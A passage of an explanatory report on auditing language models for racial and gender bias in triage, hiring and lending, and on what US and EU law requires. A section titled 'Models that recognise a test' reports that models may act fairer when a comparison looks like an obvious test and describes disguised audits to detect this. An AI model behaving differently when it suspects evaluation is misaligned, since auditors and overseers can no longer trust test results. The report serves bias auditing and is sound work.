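Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue and the range across cues, not one combined figure. A report on race in the school's model might include a table like this one, which uses invented numbers. A positive gap means the model favours white students.

| Change to the file | Flip rate | Gap in places (points) | Gap in favourability |
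|---|---|---|---|
| None (same file twice) | 4% | – | – |
| Another name from the same group | 6% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Name from the other group | 7% | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Irrelevant label | 5% | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Race label | 9% | −2.0 | −0.03 |
| Informal standard English | 12% | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| AAVE | 20% | 6.0 | 0.25 |

Averaging the gaps for the three racial cues would give 1.5 points, which doesn't accurately describe any of them. In the table, the model slightly favours Black students when their race is explicit and clearly disadvantages students who write in AAVE, mostly for reasons other than informality. A full report would also include an interval for each gap, separate gaps for success and failure, the free-text coding results, and how often the model recognised each cue.

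It should also include the prompts, the settings, the raw answers and the exact model version. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, so Lukk used dated versions where available. Open-weight models are easier to audit again because anyone can keep a copy of the version tested.

The school should repeat the audit after any attempt to fix a problem, because removing identity cues or adding an instruction made some triage models less consistent. It should also check accuracy, since a model that gives everyone the same answer has a flip rate of zero even if the answer is often wrong. It should retest after any change to the prompt, even one that seems unrelated to identity. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, adding a company's description was enough to create a gap.

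Each new model version needs a full audit. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white names, but its successor GPT-4o mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points. A school that kept its correction for the first bias after switching models would have made the second bias worse. Each retest should combine the old cases, which allow a direct comparison, with new ones that nobody has used to adjust the system.

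### Models that recognise a test

Two files that differ only in the name look like a test, and a model may behave better when it detects one. When Lukk gave 14 models requests for money that differed only in the applicants' race, the typical model split the money equally every time. Lukk then disguised the test by giving the applicants different stories and rotating the names, so that each race appeared with each story equally often across the experiment. The typical model then split the money equally in only 2 per cent of cases, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121.

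Lukk suggests that the models may have recognised the obvious version as a test, but also notes that an equal split is the right answer when two requests are identical. Vohra and Ravikiran's results support the simpler explanation. Their models ranked identical applications equally whether the applicants differed in race or only in a detail such as a hobby. The models also showed no significant racial gap in hiring, lending or triage when the test was disguised.

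Auditors can't easily tell whether a model has recognised a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran offered a list of possible purposes, the models identified 70 per cent of the disguised tests as tests of fairness, but also 74 per cent of similar prompts that contained no comparison between groups. When the models had to describe the purpose in their own words, the figure for disguised tests fell to 2 per cent, so the list had evidently suggested the answer. An auditor should ask an open question about the prompt's purpose, in a separate conversation, and include prompts that aren't tests of fairness for comparison. Auditors can also run both an obvious and a disguised version of the audit. A large difference between the results would be a reason to distrust the obvious version.

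### What live records can add

Records from everyday use avoid the problem of recognition because the files are real. But real students differ in more than their names, so a gap between groups may reflect their marks, their schools or who chose to apply. Real data can also give imprecise results. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online publication, describes a study of 11 models by Prasanna Tambe and colleagues, using résumés and interview transcripts. The impact ratio showed some disparities but was too imprecise to support strong conclusions. When the researchers changed only names and pronouns, the models rated women and minority applicants slightly higher than white men.

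Live records are most useful for answering questions that constructed cases can't, such as how many students fall close to the cut-off, which cues appear in real files, and how often teachers follow the model's advice. The school can also code a sample of real explanations each month and compare the groups. A sudden change would be a reason to turn the files involved into matched pairs and test them, though it would not prove bias.

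Young and Matthews recommend that hospitals do similar monitoring, tracking flip rates over time for different groups of patients and recording each of the model's suggestions with the nurse's final decision. If the model's confidence or its agreement with the staff drops too low, they advise going back to triage without the model.

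## What the law requires to be tested

The main American and European rules on AI do not require anyone to run an audit like the school's. Some require employers to count who gets selected, and others require checks on data. The European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation but does not require explanations to be equal across groups.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, has the most specific testing requirement. An employer or employment agency may not use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

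Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers only tools that produce a "simplified output", such as a score, ranking or recommendation, and only when the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties. A model that only writes a paragraph about each applicant is probably not covered, even if it attributes men's successes to talent and women's to luck.

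The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio, its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. In the department's example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7 per cent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6 per cent). White applicants are the most-selected group, so the ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 / 51.7, or 0.84. The auditor repeats the calculation for men and women and for combinations such as Hispanic women, but not for age or disability.

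US federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, as a sign of possible discrimination. The ratio of 0.84 is just above that. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 must publish the figure but can keep using the tool unless another law forbids it.

Ratios for small groups are unreliable. In the same example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would raise it to 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

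If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this can underestimate bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose half of each group scores above a median of 50, but the top half of group A scores 80 or more and the top half of group B scores between 51 and 70. The ratio of the two shares is 1.00, yet an employer who interviews only people with scores above 75 will interview nobody from group B.

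### What an impact ratio can and cannot detect

An impact ratio compares real applicants, who differ in experience as well as identity, so it measures something different from a matched-pair test. An experiment by the hiring-software company Eightfold illustrates this. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) removed names and other personal details from résumés, then had nine language models score about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs. GPT-4o's lowest impact ratio for any racial group was 0.77, and only DeepSeek R1 stayed above 0.8 for all of them.

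The models saw no names, so these gaps must come from other differences in the résumés, such as experience or wording. By contrast, Gao and colleagues changed only the names and found race gaps of about 3 percentage points or less. An impact ratio, whether low or high, therefore doesn't establish whether a model responds to identity.

Eightfold was also comparing the models with its own product, which performed best. The margin of error for GPT-4o's ratio was 0.07 either way, so the true value could be above 0.8. The prompt asked the models to explain their scores step by step, but Anzenberg and colleagues compared only the scores across groups.

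A matched-pair test can't replace the New York audit either. The audit must use historical data from real applicants unless the employer has too few records, in which case it may use test data.

Combining data from several jobs can hide discrimination in each of them. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. The tool selects 60 men and 30 women for the first, and 30 men and 60 women for the second. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.50 for each job, but 1.00 when the jobs are combined.

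*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in 4.2 million applications that the company pymetrics screened from 2018 to 2022, using online games, not language models. Across all jobs, its models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When the researchers analysed each job separately, 10.6 per cent of jobs had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. Those jobs received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

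Federal guidelines apply the four-fifths test to each job. New York's official example combines data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators require separate figures for each position.

### How well New York enforces its law

Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers a few months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may still have complied with the law, because employers can decide that their tools aren't covered and don't have to publish that decision. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse results had a reason to keep them private.

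In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed 32 published audits and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of them never reached the right department. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. Fines under the law can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

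The law also leaves basic questions to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify whether an audit covers only the tool or the whole process, including the people who use its output. This matters for explanations because a recruiter who follows a model's score may also be influenced by the explanation beneath it.

### The European Union's AI Act

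The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are broader, but they do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including many medical devices.

The list of high-risk uses covers much of what researchers have tested. It includes recruitment, promotion and the evaluation of workers' performance, so a model that explains why an employee missed a target could count as high-risk. It also includes exam marking, school admissions, emergency patient triage and tools that help judges interpret facts and law. A developer can argue that a tool is exempt because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment, but not if the tool profiles people.

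Article 10 requires developers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to prevent or reduce them. Other articles require risk management, accuracy and human oversight. Organisations that use the system must monitor it and, where they control the input data, make sure the data suit the system's purpose. Public bodies and some private organisations must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

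None of these provisions requires an impact ratio or a comparison of the explanations given to different groups. A developer could run such a comparison as part of its risk management, and the system's performance for particular groups is relevant to its technical documentation. But the Act leaves the choice of test largely to developers and technical standards.

Article 86 lets a person ask the organisation that made a decision to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision relied on a listed high-risk system, had legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because it depends on the high-risk classification, the right will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

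Even then, each person will see only their own explanation. The loan applicant whom Claude Sonnet 4 rejected could have received a clear explanation under Article 86 without learning that the model found the same debts acceptable for someone of another religion. The right also covers only the decision, not the causes of past results, so a student refused a place may learn that her mark was too low but not that the model attributed it to low ability.

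### American hospitals and Section 1557

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which range from paper flowcharts to language models used in clinical decisions. Since May 2025, hospitals and other covered providers have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. It is unclear how actively the current administration will enforce these duties.

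The rule does not require a ratio or matched-pair test, and its duties fall on the healthcare provider, not the developer. It clearly covers a triage model that receives a patient's age and sex. Whether it covers the use of a ZIP code is less clear, because a ZIP code can suggest race without measuring it. A hospital might therefore not have to look for the kind of effect Wong found in Gemini's emergency room recommendations, although the general ban would still apply if the effect amounted to discrimination.

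The ban covers more than selection rates. If a model's summary understated a woman's needs, as Gemma's did in Rickman's English study, and an American hospital gave her less care as a result, the summary could be evidence of discrimination. But the rule doesn't require the hospital to compare summaries of men and women in advance.

### Federal employment law and the Workday case

American employment law recognises two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a practice that appears neutral but disproportionately harms a group without adequate justification, even if no one intended the harm. The impact ratio is a first check for disparate impact.

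According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, President Trump signed an order in April 2025 directing the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The commission's guidance on measuring disparate impact in AI hiring tools has also been deleted. The order did not repeal the underlying statutes, so workers and applicants can still sue.

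The best-known lawsuit is against Workday, whose software many large companies use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley sued in 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs through companies that used it. He and other plaintiffs allege discrimination based on race, age, sex and disability. Workday denies this. It told HR Dive that its customers make the hiring decisions and that its tools assess only job qualifications.

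On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss claims against Workday under California's discrimination law, including those of applicants who live outside the state. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* explains that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from California. The company could be directly liable for its role in screening applicants, even though it was not their prospective employer. Lin also allowed a claim that the software used signs such as medical leave to screen out people with health problems. She dismissed one plaintiff's race claim because the plaintiff had added it without permission.

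The ruling decided which claims could proceed, not whether the software discriminates. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal early a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday asked the court in November to break up that group and reject wider class actions, arguing that no evidence shows its AI features scored most of these people. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

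The case mostly concerns scores and rejections, not written explanations. The claim about medical leave comes closest to questioning a system's reasons, because it depends on what the software treated as a sign of poor suitability. Evidence about that may be hard to obtain. In May 2026, another judge in the case ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* reports that the data was privileged because lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. A company that tested explanations in the same way might also be able to keep the results secret.

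Written reasons can still matter in a claim of disparate treatment. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), the US Supreme Court considered comments that partners at an accounting firm had written about a woman seeking promotion, including advice to take "a course at charm school". The court accepted that such remarks could be evidence that sex stereotyping influenced the decision. A lawyer could try to use a model's appraisal in the same way, but would have to link it to the employer's actions.

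### State laws

State laws vary in whether unequal results are enough to show discrimination and in what records an employer must keep.

| State | Start | Main provision | Written explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | October 2025 | Bans discriminatory automated employment decisions, makes bias testing relevant to a claim or defence, and requires employers to keep records for four years | Can cover tools that help a person decide, but requires no comparison of explanations |
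| Illinois | January 2026 | Bans AI use that has a discriminatory effect in employment, and the use of ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups | No required test |
| Texas | January 2026 | Bans AI intended to discriminate unlawfully; disparate impact alone does not prove intent | Could be evidence of intent, but no required test |
| Connecticut | October 2026 | Bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims | No required test identified |

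The Connecticut entry is based on Mills (2026), *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that imposes duties on developers as well as employers, but in 2025 the legislature postponed its start, so there is little evidence of how it works in practice.

If a model rejected far more Black applicants than white ones without anyone intending it, the rejected applicants could have a claim under the Illinois law. Under the Texas AI law, they would need evidence of intent beyond the difference in rejections. The model's stated reasons may not provide it, because such reasons often omit the factors that influenced the decision.

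### Should the law test reasons as well as results?

Outcome tests have advantages for a regulator. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio from just the number of applicants and selections in each group, without access to the model. The same calculation works for a language model, a personality test or a human recruiter. The ratio also measures a concrete harm, such as losing the chance of a job, and nobody has to decide whether "she joined at the right time" attributes a success to luck or good judgement.

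But equal promotion rates don't show whether a model explains men's and women's success differently. Suppose a company promotes 20 of 50 men and 20 of 50 women, an impact ratio of 1.00, but its model's appraisals credit the men's results to ability and the women's to a strong market. If the company later uses those appraisals to choose one head of department, an impact ratio can't reveal any disadvantage to the women from a single appointment. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) also notes that stereotyping can cause harm in everyday interactions where nobody is allocating a job or other resource.

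Relying on outcome tests is reasonable for a large employer that makes thousands of similar decisions, because harmful explanations should eventually produce unequal results that an audit can detect. This argument is less convincing for senior appointments, or when a new employer sees someone's old appraisal, because no single audit would connect the explanation to the later decision.

But testing only explanations would be worse. A developer could train a model to write the same bland praise for everyone while its selections remained biased. Regulators also have no equivalent of the four-fifths guideline for explanations, and researchers have not established how large a difference in credit or blame must be to affect someone's career.

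A more practical first step would be to require employers to keep each explanation with the decision it accompanied, and to compare a sample of the explanations across groups. California already requires employers to keep data that automated employment systems produce, which probably includes written assessments. If an applicant there brought a claim, investigators could then examine what the model wrote about other candidates as well as whom it recommended.
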